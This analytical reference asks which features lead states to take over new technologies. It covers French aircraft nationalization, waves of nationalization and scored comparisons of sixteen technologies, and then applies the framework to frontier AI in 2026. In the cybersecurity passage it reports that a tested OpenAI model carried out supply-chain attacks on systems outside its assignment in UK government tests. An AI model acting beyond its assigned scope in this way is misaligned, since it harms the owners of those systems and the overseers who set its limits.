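In France the cause was the election of the Popular Front, an alliance of Socialists, Communists and the more moderate Radicals, which came to power in June 1936 after promising to nationalize the war industries. Chapman (1990) notes in *State Capitalism and Working-Class Radicalism in the French Aircraft Industry* that even center-right politicians accepted nationalizing arms makers. The state had run arsenals for centuries, and many veterans resented the profits that private arms makers had earned in World War I. It was unclear at first whether the promise covered aircraft makers, which also sold to civilian customers.

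Labor politics helped bring about the nationalization of France's aircraft industry. Aircraft workers began occupying their factories in May, and in June they won the best wages in French metalworking after the new air minister, Pierre Cot, pressed employers to agree. The strikes left the employers too divided to resist nationalization, and some expected to gain from it. Cot hoped state ownership would reduce labor conflict. He also wanted to merge and modernize the industry's small, inefficient firms while Germany rearmed.

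Cot wanted 400 million francs to buy out the owners, but parliament gave him 270 million. He put about 80% of airframe production into five regional companies, with the state owning two-thirds of the shares. The largest engine maker's stock alone was worth 231 million francs, so he bought minority stakes in two engine makers and took over only a smaller one, with about 10% of the engine market. The high cost of building a technology can push a state toward ownership, but here the high price of existing firms limited it.

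Cot also needed the firms' designers, so he put two of the best, Henry Potez and Marcel Bloch, in charge of state companies, let them keep their research facilities, and paid them a percentage on aircraft built to their designs. Other ministries used the same law differently. The War Ministry took nine munitions firms and ran them directly, while the Naval Ministry took two minor firms and left shipbuilding alone.

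Other governments also needed more aircraft, but they did not nationalize most of their manufacturers. Britain brought car companies into aircraft production, though it later nationalized Power Jets, and the United States relied on private manufacturers. The French government took the strikers' side and had already promised to nationalize arms production, unlike the US government during the 1941 strike at North American Aviation.

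### Waves of nationalization

The year also mattered. Mulder finds that governments have nationalized in waves, across many industries and countries at once.

| Wave | Main industries | Conditions that made takeovers easier or more attractive |
|---|---|---|
| 1931–38 | Banking and manufacturing | Financial crisis, and capital controls that kept investors from moving money abroad |
| 1945–52 | Manufacturing, utilities and transportation | Stable exchange rates, and inflation that reduced the real cost of compensation |
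| 1970–79 | Energy and commodities | Newly independent states, high commodity prices and inflation |
| Since 2020 | Commodities, utilities and mining | Supply shocks, inflation and rivalry between states |

Successful takeovers also encourage others. In 1975, at the peak of the third wave, 28 countries carried out 83 expropriations.

France nationalized aircraft makers in the first wave, and France and Britain nationalized electricity in the second. Timing therefore explains part of the apparent difference between countries. A French government of the 1920s would have found it much harder to nationalize aircraft makers, regardless of the technology.

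A wave of nationalization does not determine what each country takes over. In the 1930s the American government nationalized about a third of the country's financial capital, by Mulder's figures, but no aircraft makers. Mulder lists Japan among the postwar nationalizers, but its power companies kept control of their commercial reactors. The telephone also fits the waves poorly. Mulder includes it among Britain's takeovers of the late 1940s, but the Post Office already owned the system by 1912.

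The waves are also a weak guide to new technologies, because most of the industries involved were mature, and oil wells and mines cannot move abroad to escape expropriation. Mulder's definition includes forced sales from one private owner to another, which are not state takeovers. Still, his evidence is a reason to be careful when comparing a technology from 1917 with one from 1975, since governments' general willingness to take ownership may have differed between those years.

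### Private experts and state control

Governments also change how they control a single technology. Johansen and Kruck (2025), in *The competence–control trade-off in military AI innovation*, trace such changes to a trade-off. A state wants private experts to be as capable as possible, but it also wants to control what they develop and who obtains it, and it cannot maximize both. Strict oversight reduces the experts' independence and slows their work. Without oversight, they may refuse to build what the state needs, or may sell it to a rival.

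The aim officials favor depends on two pressures. When technology changes rapidly and the change comes mainly from private firms, officials choose light rules because they know too little to direct the work. When rivalry with another state is intense, they build up government laboratories and agencies because they no longer want to depend on companies with their own interests. If both pressures are strong, officials keep relying on private firms but impose binding rules, monitoring and penalties. If both are moderate, the state and the firms develop the technology together.

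Johansen and Kruck test the theory on American policy toward autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without further human intervention.

| Period | Technical change | Rivalry with China | Main form of control | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1990s | Moderate | Moderate | Joint development | Military research agency works with firms and universities |
| 2000s to mid-2010s | Strong | Moderate | Light rules | Prize contests for self-driving vehicles, and ethics guidelines written by industry |
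| Mid- to late 2010s | Moderate | Strong | State capacity | Pentagon opens a joint AI center in 2018 |
| Early 2020s | Strong | Strong | Hard regulation | Ban on exporting AI chips to China |

Military spending is one measure of rivalry. The United States outspent China about thirteen to one in the 1990s, seven to one in 2010 and 3.7 to one in 2015. AI patents are one measure of technical change. They nearly tripled between 2000 and 2010, leveled off in the 2010s and then rose 62.7% from 2021 to 2022.

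Each approach also created problems that led officials to try another. When rules were light, the Army treated Boeing almost as a partner in a program to build networked vehicles. It found the work hard to oversee and eventually canceled the program. When the Pentagon turned to in-house capacity, it struggled to compete with companies for skilled staff. The Navy's planned combat drone ended up as a refueling aircraft.

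Johansen and Kruck reject three other explanations for this pattern. The youth of military AI as a field may make its institutions easy to change, but it does not explain why successive reforms contradicted one another. Party politics is a poor explanation because the policy shifts do not line up well with changes of party. Light rules began under George W. Bush, a Republican, and continued under Barack Obama, a Democrat. The shift to state capacity began in Obama's second term and peaked under Donald Trump, a Republican, and hard regulation came under Joe Biden, a Democrat. Business lobbying does not fit well either, because American firms were still ahead when controls tightened, and the chip ban cost them sales.

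The evidence is suggestive but thin. Each combination of the two pressures appears only once, in one country and one group of weapons. The account of the third period also assumes that AI slowed down in the mid- to late 2010s. Patent counts support this, but in 2016 the program AlphaGo beat one of the world's best Go players, and in 2017 Google researchers introduced the transformer, the design behind today's language models. Johansen and Kruck also list the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons as part of this period, although it dates from 2012 and consists of rules.

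Even if the theory is right, it explains measures short of takeover better than takeover itself. Johansen and Kruck report no case in which the government took over a private developer. In 1946, atomic technology was changing fast and rivalry with the Soviet Union was growing, so the theory would seem to predict strict regulation of private firms. Congress instead created a government monopoly, perhaps because the government already owned the plants and could keep hiring the contractors who ran them.

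### What the six variables can and cannot explain

The six variables cannot explain close political decisions. If seven members of the House had switched sides in 1956, the government would have built six large reactors, even though the cost of reactors, their military importance and the market for electricity would have been the same.

Some of the variables differ between countries. Japan imported its reactors and had no bomb program to protect, so the technology's origin and the need for secrecy there differed from those in the United States. A score therefore applies to a technology in one country at one time.

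A large civilian market also protects private owners less reliably than the American cases suggest. Electricity and telephones had many paying customers, yet European governments took them over. American banks and software companies could use their customers' demand for encryption to win support in Congress. French aircraft makers, who also sold to civilian buyers, had lost most of their political allies by the summer of 1936.

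The technology's features seem to matter most when a state wants to keep others from getting it. The United States, Britain and France chose different owners for reactors, but all three kept ownership of their nuclear weapons. For electricity, telephones and aircraft, they mainly wanted a reliable supply, which they could get from either a state company or a private one, so party programs, strikes and old laws had more influence on ownership.

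Most of the cases are American, so they cannot show how often other governments would take over a technology. A factor such as the need for secrecy might still make takeover more likely in every country, even if takeover is much more common in France to begin with.

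## Which variables best separate takeover from release?

Capital intensity separates takeover from release better than any of the other five variables. In the sixteen cases, states took over most of the technologies that were expensive to build and few of the cheap ones. The other variables barely distinguish the two groups, and three of them differ slightly in the opposite direction from what was expected.

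### The scores

The scores are this reference's own judgments from the facts of each case and are not based on a published dataset. A question mark means a reasonable person could choose the opposite score. "Cost only" means the technology was expensive but private investors were willing to pay for it, and counts as a yes unless the text says otherwise.

| Technology | State origin | Military salience at birth | Wartime emergence | Capital intensity | Need for secrecy | Civilian market | Outcome | Years |
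|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Radio | No | Yes? | No | No | No | Yes | Takeover | 3 |
| Telephone and telegraph | No? | No | No | Cost only | No | Yes | Takeover | 1 |
| Nitrogen fixation | No | Yes? | Yes | Yes | No | Yes? | Takeover? | 15+ |
| Naval fire control | Yes? | Yes | No | No | Yes? | No | Partial? | 21+ |
| Aircraft | No | No? | Yes? | No? | No | No | Release | – |
| Jet engines | No? | Yes | Yes | Yes | No? | No | Partial | 2 |
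| Synthetic rubber | No | No? | Yes | Yes | No | Yes? | Takeover | 13 |
| Penicillin | No? | Yes | Yes | No? | No | Yes | Release | – |
| Atomic energy | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Takeover | 8 for reactors, 80 so far for weapons |
| Electronic computers | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes? | No | Yes? | Release | – |
| Semiconductors | No | Yes? | No | No | No | No? | Release | – |
| Space launch | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | No? | No | Partial? | About 30 |
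| Communications satellites | No | No? | No | Cost only | No | Yes | Partial | 10+ |
| Packet-switched networks | Yes | Yes? | No | No | No | Yes? | Release? | – |
| Cryptography | No? | Yes | No | No | Yes | Yes? | Release | – |
| Recombinant DNA | No | No | No | No | No | Yes | Release | – |

Of the 96 yes-or-no scores, 25 are doubtful. Seven of these concern military salience, because it is hard to establish what officers thought of a technology when it first worked. For example, the Army bought its first airplane at least four years after the Wright brothers flew in 1903, which suggests it saw no urgent use for one at the time.

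The civilian-market variable was hard to score consistently. Recombinant DNA gets a yes because there was already demand for animal insulin. By the same rule, synthetic rubber gets a yes because motorists were already buying natural rubber. That score is doubtful, though, because natural rubber was cheaper and few motorists would have chosen synthetic.

The classification of four outcomes is also doubtful. The Army's nitrate plants hardly produced anything, so nitrogen fixation might be only a partial takeover. Ford Instrument stayed private while the Navy controlled its sales, so fire control is a mixed case, though one could call it a release. The government ran all American space launches for decades but bought its rockets from companies, and someone who gives more weight to the launches would call that a takeover. The Defense Department funded and ran ARPANET, so packet-switched networks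 could count as a partial takeover.

### How separation works

Separation is the takeover rate among cases where a variable is present, minus the rate among cases where it is absent. A takeover counts as 1, a partial takeover as ½ and a release as 0. If *T₁* is the total for the *n₁* cases with the variable, and *T₀* is the total for the *n₀* cases without it,

*separation = T₁/n₁ − T₀/n₀*

Capital intensity separates takeover from release by 50 percentage points when each partial takeover counts as half. Of the eight capital-intensive technologies, four ended in takeover (the telephone and telegraph, nitrogen fixation, synthetic rubber and atomic energy), three in partial takeover (jet engines, space launch and communications satellites) and one, the computer, in release. That is 5.5 of 8, or 69%. The other eight include one takeover (radio), one partial takeover (fire control) and six releases,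 which is 1.5 of 8, or 19%.

| Variable | Cases with it | Takeover rate | Cases without it | Takeover rate | Separation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capital intensity | 8 | 69% | 8 | 19% | +50 |
| Wartime emergence | 7 | 50% | 9 | 39% | +11 |
| Need for secrecy | 3 | 50% | 13 | 42% | +8 |
| Civilian market | 10 | 45% | 6 | 42% | +3 |
| State origin | 5 | 40% | 11 | 45% | −5 |
| Military salience at birth | 11 | 41% | 5 | 50% | −9 |

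A civilian market was expected to make takeover less likely, but its score of +3 is in the opposite direction. Civilians were already buying the product in four of the five full takeovers, though two of those cases are doubtful, and atomic energy is the only clear exception. State origin and military salience were expected to make takeover more likely, but both have small negative scores. The list is a poor test of military salience because it consists of technologies that governments cared about, and only five of them lack it.

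Luck could produce some of these gaps. If capital intensity had no effect and the eight capital-intensive cases were a random draw from the sixteen, the separation would be 50 points or more in 275 of the 12,870 possible draws, or about 2%. But there were six variables to try, and if they were independent, the chance that at least one would do this well by luck is about 12%.

### Testing combinations

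Single variables can mislead if they matter only in combination. The sociologist Charles Ragin developed qualitative comparative analysis (QCA) in the 1980s to identify which combinations of conditions go with an outcome. Rubinson and Ragin (2025) explain in *Qualitative Comparative Analysis for Qualitative Field Research* that it suits studies of about 10 to 50 cases, which are too many to keep in one's head but too few for most statistics. They also warn that QCA is the wrong tool for measuring each variable's separate effect. The separation figures are meant to measure that effect, so QCA serves here only to check combinations.

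The researcher lists every possible combination of conditions in a truth table. If two cases have the same outcome and differ on only one condition, that condition is irrelevant to the outcome given the others. Nitrogen fixation and synthetic rubber, for instance, differ only in military salience, and the state took over both. On these scores, military salience made no difference for an expensive wartime technology of private origin with civilian buyers and little need for secrecy.

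Six yes-or-no variables give 2⁶ = 64 combinations, and the sixteen cases fill only 15 of them. Rihoux (2016) suggests at least three cases per variable, or 18 here, and preferably as many cases as there are combinations. With 49 combinations empty, the method cannot show what would happen to, for example, a cheap technology that a state laboratory invented during a world war and wanted to keep secret.

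Still, thirteen pairs of cases differ on only one variable. In three of them, that variable is capital intensity, and each time the more expensive technology moved further into state hands. The state took over nitrogen fixation but not penicillin, and the telephone but not recombinant DNA. Communications satellites, which ended in partial takeover, also differ from recombinant DNA only in cost. No other variable points in the expected direction in every pair. Radio and cryptography differ only in the need for secrecy, yet the state took over radio, which did not need it. The pairs are weaker evidence than they look, because technologies as different as the telephone and recombinant DNA can match on six crude scores.

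QCA measures sufficiency by consistency, the share of cases with a condition that also have the outcome. In an analysis of survey respondents who avoided poverty, Ragin (2024) accepts a consistency of 0.745 as at least moderate. For cases such as organizations or countries, Rubinson and Ragin treat anything below 0.80 as substantially inconsistent. Capital intensity has a consistency of 0.69, the same as its takeover rate, so it does not qualify as sufficient for takeover. If partial takeovers count as full ones, its consistency rises to 7 out of 8, or 0.88, which meets both standards.

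To count as necessary, a condition must be present in at least 90% of the cases that have the outcome. Capital intensity is present in four of the five full takeovers, all but radio, so it narrowly fails this test.

### Are there two routes to takeover?

The case histories suggest two routes to state takeover. In one, wartime shortage leads the state to take over a technology that it later gives back. In the other, secrecy and a lack of civilian customers lead to a lasting state monopoly.

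Among the six variables, wartime emergence combined with capital intensity is the closest match to the shortage route. Five cases have both, and their takeover rate is 70%. Synthetic rubber fits well, since the government sold the plants after about 13 years. Computers don't fit because nobody took them over, and nitrogen fixation doesn't fit because the government kept the plants. Radio and the telephone should be the best examples, since the state returned both within three years, but the combination excludes them because both industries existed before the war.

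Atomic energy and naval fire control both combined a need for secrecy with no civilian market. State control lasted a long time in both, as the hypothesis predicts, but only atomic energy was a full takeover, and one case is not enough to establish that this combination leads to takeover.

The two routes together cover six cases with a takeover rate of 67%, compared with 30% for the other ten. This 37-point separation is smaller than the one for capital intensity alone, so the scores do not support the two-route hypothesis.

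The telephone and communications satellites have identical scores but different outcomes, and AT&T was the leading American company in both fields. In QCA, this is a contradiction, which Rubinson and Ragin treat as a reason to go back to the cases and look for a missing condition. War is an obvious candidate, because the telephone takeover happened during a world war and the satellite decision did not.

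The wartime variable records when a technology emerged, but whether the technology was in use or under development during a world war may matter more. Ten of the sixteen technologies were, and their takeover rate is 60%, compared with 17% for the six that began after 1945. All five full takeovers are among the ten. This version of the war variable has a separation of 43 points and is the only condition that passes the test for necessity.

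| | Capital-intensive | Not capital-intensive |
|---|---|---|
| In use or under development during a world war | 4.5 out of 6 (75%) | 1.5 out of 4 (38%) |
| Began after 1945 | 1 out of 2 (50%) | 0 out of 4 (0%) |

The pattern in this table deserves less trust than the original six results because the new variable came from looking at the cases the old one got wrong. It also cannot separate the effect of war from the effects of other changes after 1945, such as a shift in political willingness to nationalize. But it is consistent with the history of radio and the telephone, where officials got powers in wartime that Congress had refused them in peacetime.

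Release needs its own test, because the conditions that prevent an outcome are often not just the reverse of those that produce it. All four technologies that were cheap and began after 1945 (semiconductors, packet-switched networks, cryptography and recombinant DNA) stayed private, though the outcome for networks is doubtful. That combination covers only four of the seven releases. The state left the other three, aircraft, penicillin and computers, in private hands despite a world war.

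### Do the rankings survive?

Truth tables give a combination the same weight whether it appears in one case or fifty, so a single case can change the result. Thomann and Maggetti (2017), in *Designing Research With Qualitative Comparative Analysis (QCA)*, recommend checks such as changing thresholds and adding or dropping conditions. They think dropping cases is mainly useful when researchers do not know their cases well, but with only sixteen cases, checking how much each one affects the result is worthwhile.

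The table below shows the calculation repeated with every doubtful yes or no reversed, with each case left out in turn, and without the seven technologies that emerged in wartime.

| Variable | As scored | Doubtful scores reversed | One case left out | Wartime cases removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capital intensity | +50 | +40 | +46 to +62 | +42 |
| Wartime emergence | +11 | +23 | +3 to +19 | – |
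| Need for secrecy | +8 | +8 | −17 to +33 | −18 |
| Civilian market | +3 | −3 | −5 to +15 | +8 |
| State origin | −5 | −13 | −20 to +5 | −8 |
| Military salience at birth | −9 | −10 | −22 to +3 | −17 |

Capital intensity ranks first in every column, but the order of the other variables changes. Secrecy has a separation of −17 without atomic energy and +33 without cryptography, so this small sample provides almost no evidence about secrecy in general.

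Reversing only the doubtful scores that favor capital intensity cuts its separation to 30 points. This is a harsher test than reversing all the doubtful scores at once, because those changes can cancel out. Choosing which scores to reverse in the same way can move the civilian market anywhere from −37 to +37 and military salience from −53 to +35. Either variable could therefore come out ahead of capital intensity, but only if every doubt were resolved against capital intensity and in favor of that variable.

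The narrower reading of capital intensity, which counts a technology only if private investors would not pay for it, is a more serious challenge. It removes the telephone and communications satellites from the capital-intensive group and reduces the separation to 37 points, still the highest of the six variables. If we also resolve the doubts about aircraft, penicillin and computers against capital intensity, the separation drops to 13 points.

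The doubtful outcomes matter less for capital intensity. Changing all four leaves its separation at +50 because the changes cancel out, though secrecy falls to −13 and state origin rises to +9. Capital intensity also stays in first place however partial takeovers are counted, with a separation of 38 points if they count as releases and 63 if they count as takeovers. But the same switch moves the civilian market from +23 to −17, because four of the five full takeovers had a civilian market and three of the four partial ones did not.

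Radio and the telephone emerged in peacetime, but the state took them over during a war, so a stricter check removes them along with the wartime cases. This leaves seven cases, none of which is a full takeover. Capital intensity still has a separation of 40 points, but this now depends on only three partial takeovers. State origin rises to +21 and the civilian market falls to −21, both in the expected direction. These variables may matter more in peacetime, but seven cases are far too few to tell.

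QCA can also find patterns in random data. Gibson and Vann (2016), in *The Bootstrapped Robustness Assessment for Qualitative Comparative Analysis*, ran it on a very large number of random datasets with 10 to 60 cases and one to six conditions. Requiring a minimum number of cases per combination was the best protection against false patterns, and each additional case required cut the odds of one by about half. Requiring two cases per combination here would eliminate every row of the truth table except the one that the telephone and communications satellites share. The combinations above therefore describe these sixteen cases and cannot support a forecast by themselves.

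### Could the outcomes have caused the scores?

A variable can look like a cause when it is partly a result. *Insights and Pitfalls* (Collier and Mahoney 1996) describes this problem in research on democracy and economic growth. If growth affects what kind of government a country has, comparing growth under different governments will not show how the governments affected growth.

Secrecy is the variable that most obviously risks measuring takeover itself, because classification is a form of state control. The secrecy scores therefore ignore classification. The three technologies that scored yes for secrecy had three different outcomes, which would be unlikely if secrecy and takeover were the same thing. The overlap is still a fair concern for atomic energy, because Congress created the monopoly and the secrecy rules in the same act.

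Civilian markets can also grow after release, so scoring them at the time of the first choice reduces this problem. Judged from today, all sixteen technologies except naval fire control have had substantial civilian uses, so the variable would hardly separate takeover from release. But early scoring doesn't entirely remove the state's influence, because the government's own standard had already created some of the demand for encryption.

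The same objection applies to capital intensity, and it matters more there because capital intensity is the variable that best separates takeover from release. Governments at war wanted rubber and explosives quickly and in huge quantities, which made the plants more expensive than a gradual private expansion would have been. State involvement may therefore have caused some of the cost.

Some evidence counts against this explanation. The telephone network and the first communications satellites were expensive before the state intervened, and both ended in full or partial takeover. The narrow version of the variable is harder to defend. If private investors will not pay for something, either the state pays or nobody builds it, and state funding is already a step toward state ownership. Funding doesn't have to lead to ownership, though, as shown by computers, which the government funded through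 contracts.

### Can six overlapping variables be told apart?

Several variables tend to occur together. All five technologies of state origin had military salience at birth, and so did all three that needed secrecy. Atomic energy has every feature that should encourage takeover and lacks the one that should discourage it. It differs from every other case on at least two variables, so comparing cases cannot show which of its features mattered.

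Capital intensity overlaps with war, since five of the seven wartime technologies were expensive, but its effect can be tested separately among wartime and other technologies. Among the wartime technologies, the takeover rate is 70% for the five expensive ones and zero for aircraft and penicillin, the two that were not. Among the other nine, it is 67% for the three expensive ones and 25% for the remaining six. Wartime emergence therefore does not seem to explain the effect of cost. Separating all six variables this way would need many more cases. Politics, which is not among the six, may also have influenced both how much a government would spend and how willing it was to own things.

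### Does hindsight bias the scores?

Whoever scores these cases already knows how they ended, which can influence what looks important. Fixed dates and definitions only partly prevent this. A scorer who knows that the government bought the rubber plants will easily remember that private companies hesitated, but may forget that those companies had seemed ready to pay a quarter of the cost.

Reversing the doubtful scores tests for part of this bias but does not catch confident scores that are wrong. A more demanding test is to count how many scores, including confident ones, would have to change to remove the separation. For capital intensity, it disappears only if at least four technologies change groups, for example if two full takeovers leave the capital-intensive group and two cheap releases join it. Aircraft and penicillin could be the two releases, since their scores are already doubtful,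 but the takeovers' scores are confident, and changing those for atomic energy or synthetic rubber would be hard to justify. A better check would be for several people to score the cases separately, using only documents from before the decision, and then compare their answers. The scorers would already know who ended up owning the atomic bomb, but the check might work for fire control or nitrogen fixation.

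### Are the famous cases typical?

Historians write more about dramatic takeovers than about technologies that governments never thought of owning. *How the Cases You Choose Affect the Answers You Get* (Geddes, 1990) shows how badly this kind of selection can mislead. Scholars had studied a few fast-growing economies, such as South Korea and Taiwan, seen that their governments repressed labor, and concluded that repression helped growth. Repression seemed to explain about 56% of the variation in growth in a sample of East Asian countries, but it explained only 7% in a much wider sample of developing countries, where more repression went with slightly slower growth.

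Choosing mostly American cases is like choosing East Asian ones, because both come from a place where the outcome is unusually common or rare. France nationalized most of its airframe production in the 1930s, so a list of French cases might have a higher takeover rate and perhaps a different ranking of variables.

The comparison includes technologies that the state released, so it avoids the worst form of selecting cases by their outcome. Studying only cases with high outcomes usually makes a real cause look weaker, and close study of individual cases does not correct this. In an invented example from Collier and Mahoney, it reduces the slope between cause and effect from 0.77 to 0.18. But they also warn against widening a comparison until it mixes cases with different causes, which is a reason to leave out the railroads and steel mills.

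Rubinson and Ragin advise including only cases where the outcome was possible. That supports leaving out disposable diapers, but recombinant DNA is a borderline case because no agency wanted to own it.

In simulations, Pluemper, Troeger and Neumayer (2019) also found that some rules for choosing cases lead to correct conclusions about causes much more reliably than others. *Will the US Government Control the First AGI?*, the source of the 28% figure, chose technologies for their similarity to advanced AI. The sixteen cases here cover a range of owners and periods. That range helps in comparing variables, but it makes the overall takeover rate of 44% meaningless as a forecast.

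Suppose takeovers were four times as likely as releases to make the list, but the list is otherwise fair. Counting each release four times corrects for this. The takeover rate drops to 35% for expensive technologies and 5% for cheap ones, which reduces the separation from 50 points to 30. The odds of takeover are still about nine and a half times as high for expensive technologies, because the correction divides both groups' odds by four. Capital intensity would still matter, although takeover would be much less common than the sixteen cases suggest.

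This correction assumes that historians overlook expensive releases no more often than cheap ones. If they overlook expensive ones more often, the result is fragile. Adding just five expensive technologies that stayed private, such as mobile telephone networks and fiber-optic cables, would reduce the separation from 50 points to 24.

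## Where does AI score on each variable?

As of December 2026, AI has the same six scores as the telephone and communications satellites. It was expensive to build and had paying civilian customers when politicians first talked about taking it over. It lacks the other four features. Private companies still own and direct the leading developers, so AI counts as a case of release. But the U.S. government has begun to influence when the developers launch their strongest models.

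The scores cover frontier AI, the most capable models of the time and the companies that train them. Its date of birth is debatable, so "birth" here means the period from 2017, when Google researchers introduced the transformer from which today's models descend, to November 2022, when OpenAI's ChatGPT brought them to a mass public. The first choice came no later than June 2026. By then a draft bill by Senator Marsha Blackburn had mentioned "potential nationalization or other strategic measures" for superintelligent AI, according to The Cairo Review, and President Trump was talking about public stakes in the leading developers.

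| Variable | AI's score | Best argument for the other score |
|---|---|---|
| State origin | No | The Navy and the Defense Department paid for much of the early research |
| Military salience at birth | No? | The Pentagon opened a joint AI center in 2018 |
| Wartime emergence | No | Rivalry with China could work like a war |
| Capital intensity | Cost only | Private investors are willing to pay |
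| Need for secrecy | No? | Hacking tools lose much of their value if rivals have them too |
| Civilian market | Yes | Companies keep some of their strongest models off the market |

### Private laboratories and public research

Private companies made frontier AI work. Google employed the inventors of the transformer, and OpenAI and Anthropic trained their models with private money.

The case for a state origin goes back to the 1950s, when the Office of Naval Research supported Frank Rosenblatt's perceptron, an early neural network. The critic who said that neural networks began with minimal government involvement therefore understated the Navy's role. The Defense Department's research agency later funded much of the academic AI research in the United States. If AI began with the perceptron, both state origin and military salience should probably be scored as yes. But the perceptron could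 only sort simple patterns, and general research funding does not count as state origin here.

### Military interest came late

AI scores no on early military use, but that score is doubtful. Armed forces had little use for language models when they first worked. The best evidence against the score is the AI center the Pentagon opened in 2018, though this was before language models could do much.

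Military interest is now high, mostly because of hacking. Anthropic's Mythos model finds software vulnerabilities so well that the company gave it only to selected technology companies and organizations responsible for critical software. According to reports in June, the NSA was using it to look for weaknesses in Chinese networks. Anthropic has also placed engineers inside the agency.

OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra raised similar concerns. In *Path to Astra* (2026), OpenAI named it the company's first model at the "Critical" level for cybersecurity, the highest in its risk framework. The UK government's AI Security Institute tested a version without OpenAI's cyber safeguards on simulated networks. In 29.2% of runs, the model completed a supply-chain attack, which reaches its target through a software supplier, on systems outside its assignment. The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3% of runs, as The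 Next Web reported in *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026).

Neither result proves that Astra would be useful in a war. OpenAI rates its own models, and the British test used a version that ordinary customers can't get. But a military that was indifferent to language models in 2020 now has good reason to want the best ones and to worry about who else has them.

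### Rivalry without a world war

Only the two world wars count as wartime here, so this score is firm. A new war would not change it, because companies have already built AI at scale in peacetime.

Rivalry between the United States and China could have the same effect on takeovers as a war. The Cold War is evidence against this, since it brought heavy federal spending but few new takeovers. The two governments are also cooperating a little. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), applauds the White House for setting up a hotline with China to report AI incidents. He also supports three bills to tighten export controls on advanced American technology, which Congress may add to a defense law that must pass by the end of the year, according to The Business Times' *‘Beyond our control’*.

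The Cairo Review describes how rivalry could still lead to takeover. Chinese analysts see the engineers at the NSA as evidence that the American companies already serve the state, and American analysts often regard Chinese developers as effectively nationalized. If each government increases its control in response to the other, both could end up with more control than either wanted.

### Enormous costs, private money

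Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned to spend about $725 billion on capital projects in 2026, up 77% from 2025, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026*. Much of that is for AI data centers. The total is more than 2% of a year's American output, whereas the Manhattan Project's $2 billion was about 1% of output in 1945. Private funding on this scale is unusual, since the government led most earlier American megaprojects.

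Anthropic's stock market debut on November 19 showed how much private investors will pay. The company sold 956 million shares at $83 each and planned to place another $26 billion of stock privately, according to WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026). The two sales would total about $105 billion. The founders also sold more than 23 million of their own shares.

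Anthropic's public offering raised $81.3 billion. Most reports called it the largest stock offering in history, but that depends on whether the extra shares sold in SpaceX's June offering are counted. SpaceX raised $75 billion at first and $85.7 billion in total after an option to sell extra shares was exercised, according to Israel National News' *From record IPO to market surge* (2026).

The $26 billion private placement is weaker evidence of investors' confidence than the public sale. The buyers included Google, Microsoft, Nvidia, AMD, Broadcom and Amazon, several of which sell chips or computing power to Anthropic and so will get some of their money back as revenue.

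So far, Anthropic's revenue seems to cover the cost of its computing. In the first nine months of 2026, the company took in $33.24 billion and spent about $14 billion on infrastructure and computing power. The $14 billion excludes salaries and other costs, but the company also reported an adjusted operating profit of $1.6 billion for the first half of the year. Investors expect revenue to cover the cost, so the government has no funding gap to fill, whereas it had one with synthetic rubber.

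Investor confidence in AI could still collapse. Prospective buyers valued Anthropic at up to $2 trillion in early October, but after technology stocks fell sharply on November 5, the valuations under discussion were $1.2 trillion to $1.3 trillion, according to The Paypers' *Anthropic raises USD 81.3 bln in Nasdaq IPO* (2026). If investors stopped funding AI companies while the government still wanted better models, AI would resemble synthetic rubber more closely. A crash would also make the companies cheaper to buy.

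### How long could a secret last?

Most of AI's value to the state does not depend on keeping the technology from rivals. American hospitals and software companies benefit from a good model even if their Chinese counterparts have it too.

Hacking is the main exception. A vulnerability is useful to an attacker only until the target fixes it, and a rival with an equally good model can find and fix it first. The NSA therefore has a strong interest in having a better model than China, even if the rest of the economy does not. Since AI is valuable to the state for both reasons, a score of "no" on this variable is doubtful.

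Developers are already treating their best models as secrets. Anthropic now requires staff to use tightly restricted computing clusters to train and run its most sensitive models. It also postponed the first large training run of its next model from November to January 2027, partly to better protect the model's weights, according to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026), a Japanese report on Amodei's essay. The weights are a computer file, so a thief who copied them would have the model itself, not just an idea of how to build it.

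But rivals are close behind. Amodei estimates that American developers are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese models, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). Some rivals also publish their weights openly. In September the Chinese company Xiaomi said that its open model MiMo-V2.6-Pro had scored 46.3 on Artificial Analysis's index of AI ability, where Claude Opus 5.5 led with 58. An index score does not convert neatly into months, but the gap is small compared with the four years when only the United States had the atomic bomb.

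A takeover of the American companies would therefore protect a lead of perhaps a year. That may matter in hacking, where a few months' head start could expose or protect many systems, but a lead that short is a much weaker reason for a permanent monopoly. The scarce physical part of AI is the advanced chip, and the government can restrict chip exports without owning the companies that use the chips.

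According to *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026), Anthropic disclosed on November 30 that unreleased Claude models had found a new way to attack the mathematics behind new encryption standards. Experts said the attack needs an impractical amount of computing power. In the 1970s, the NSA tried to keep far less sensitive encryption research from the public. By leaving AI in private hands, the state gives up control over whether such discoveries become public, and in this case a company made the discovery and decided to announce it.

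### Customers

Anthropic's revenue was $16.96 billion in the third quarter of 2026, 47% more than in the second. OpenAI told investors in October that its annualized revenue had reached $50 billion and would reach $70 billion by the end of the year, according to an unnamed source in a Reuters report cited by The Paypers. Axios had already reported a figure near $70 billion in September, so OpenAI's revenue is uncertain, but it is a very large business by either figure. The share of American firms using AI rose from 18% to 22% in eight months, according to the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis's *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future* (2026).

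Encryption was a far smaller business than AI is now when companies persuaded the government to loosen its export rules. If having customers protects private owners from state takeover, AI's owners should be well protected.

The strongest models are less certain to have a civilian market. Many employees at OpenAI and Anthropic believe that their companies can no longer safely release their most powerful internal models, according to an Axios report that VandeHei and Allen cite. A model that nobody can sell has no civilian market, even if its developer sells weaker ones to millions of people. Nuclear technology was similar in that companies could own reactors but not bombs.

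### How far has the U.S. government gone?

The US government has not taken over any AI company. Its actions in 2026 included several lesser forms of state control, and most were voluntary or temporary.

| Event | Date | Type of control | Binding? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic | Early 2026 | Procurement | Depends on the contract |
| Executive order on frontier models | June | Early access for testing | No |
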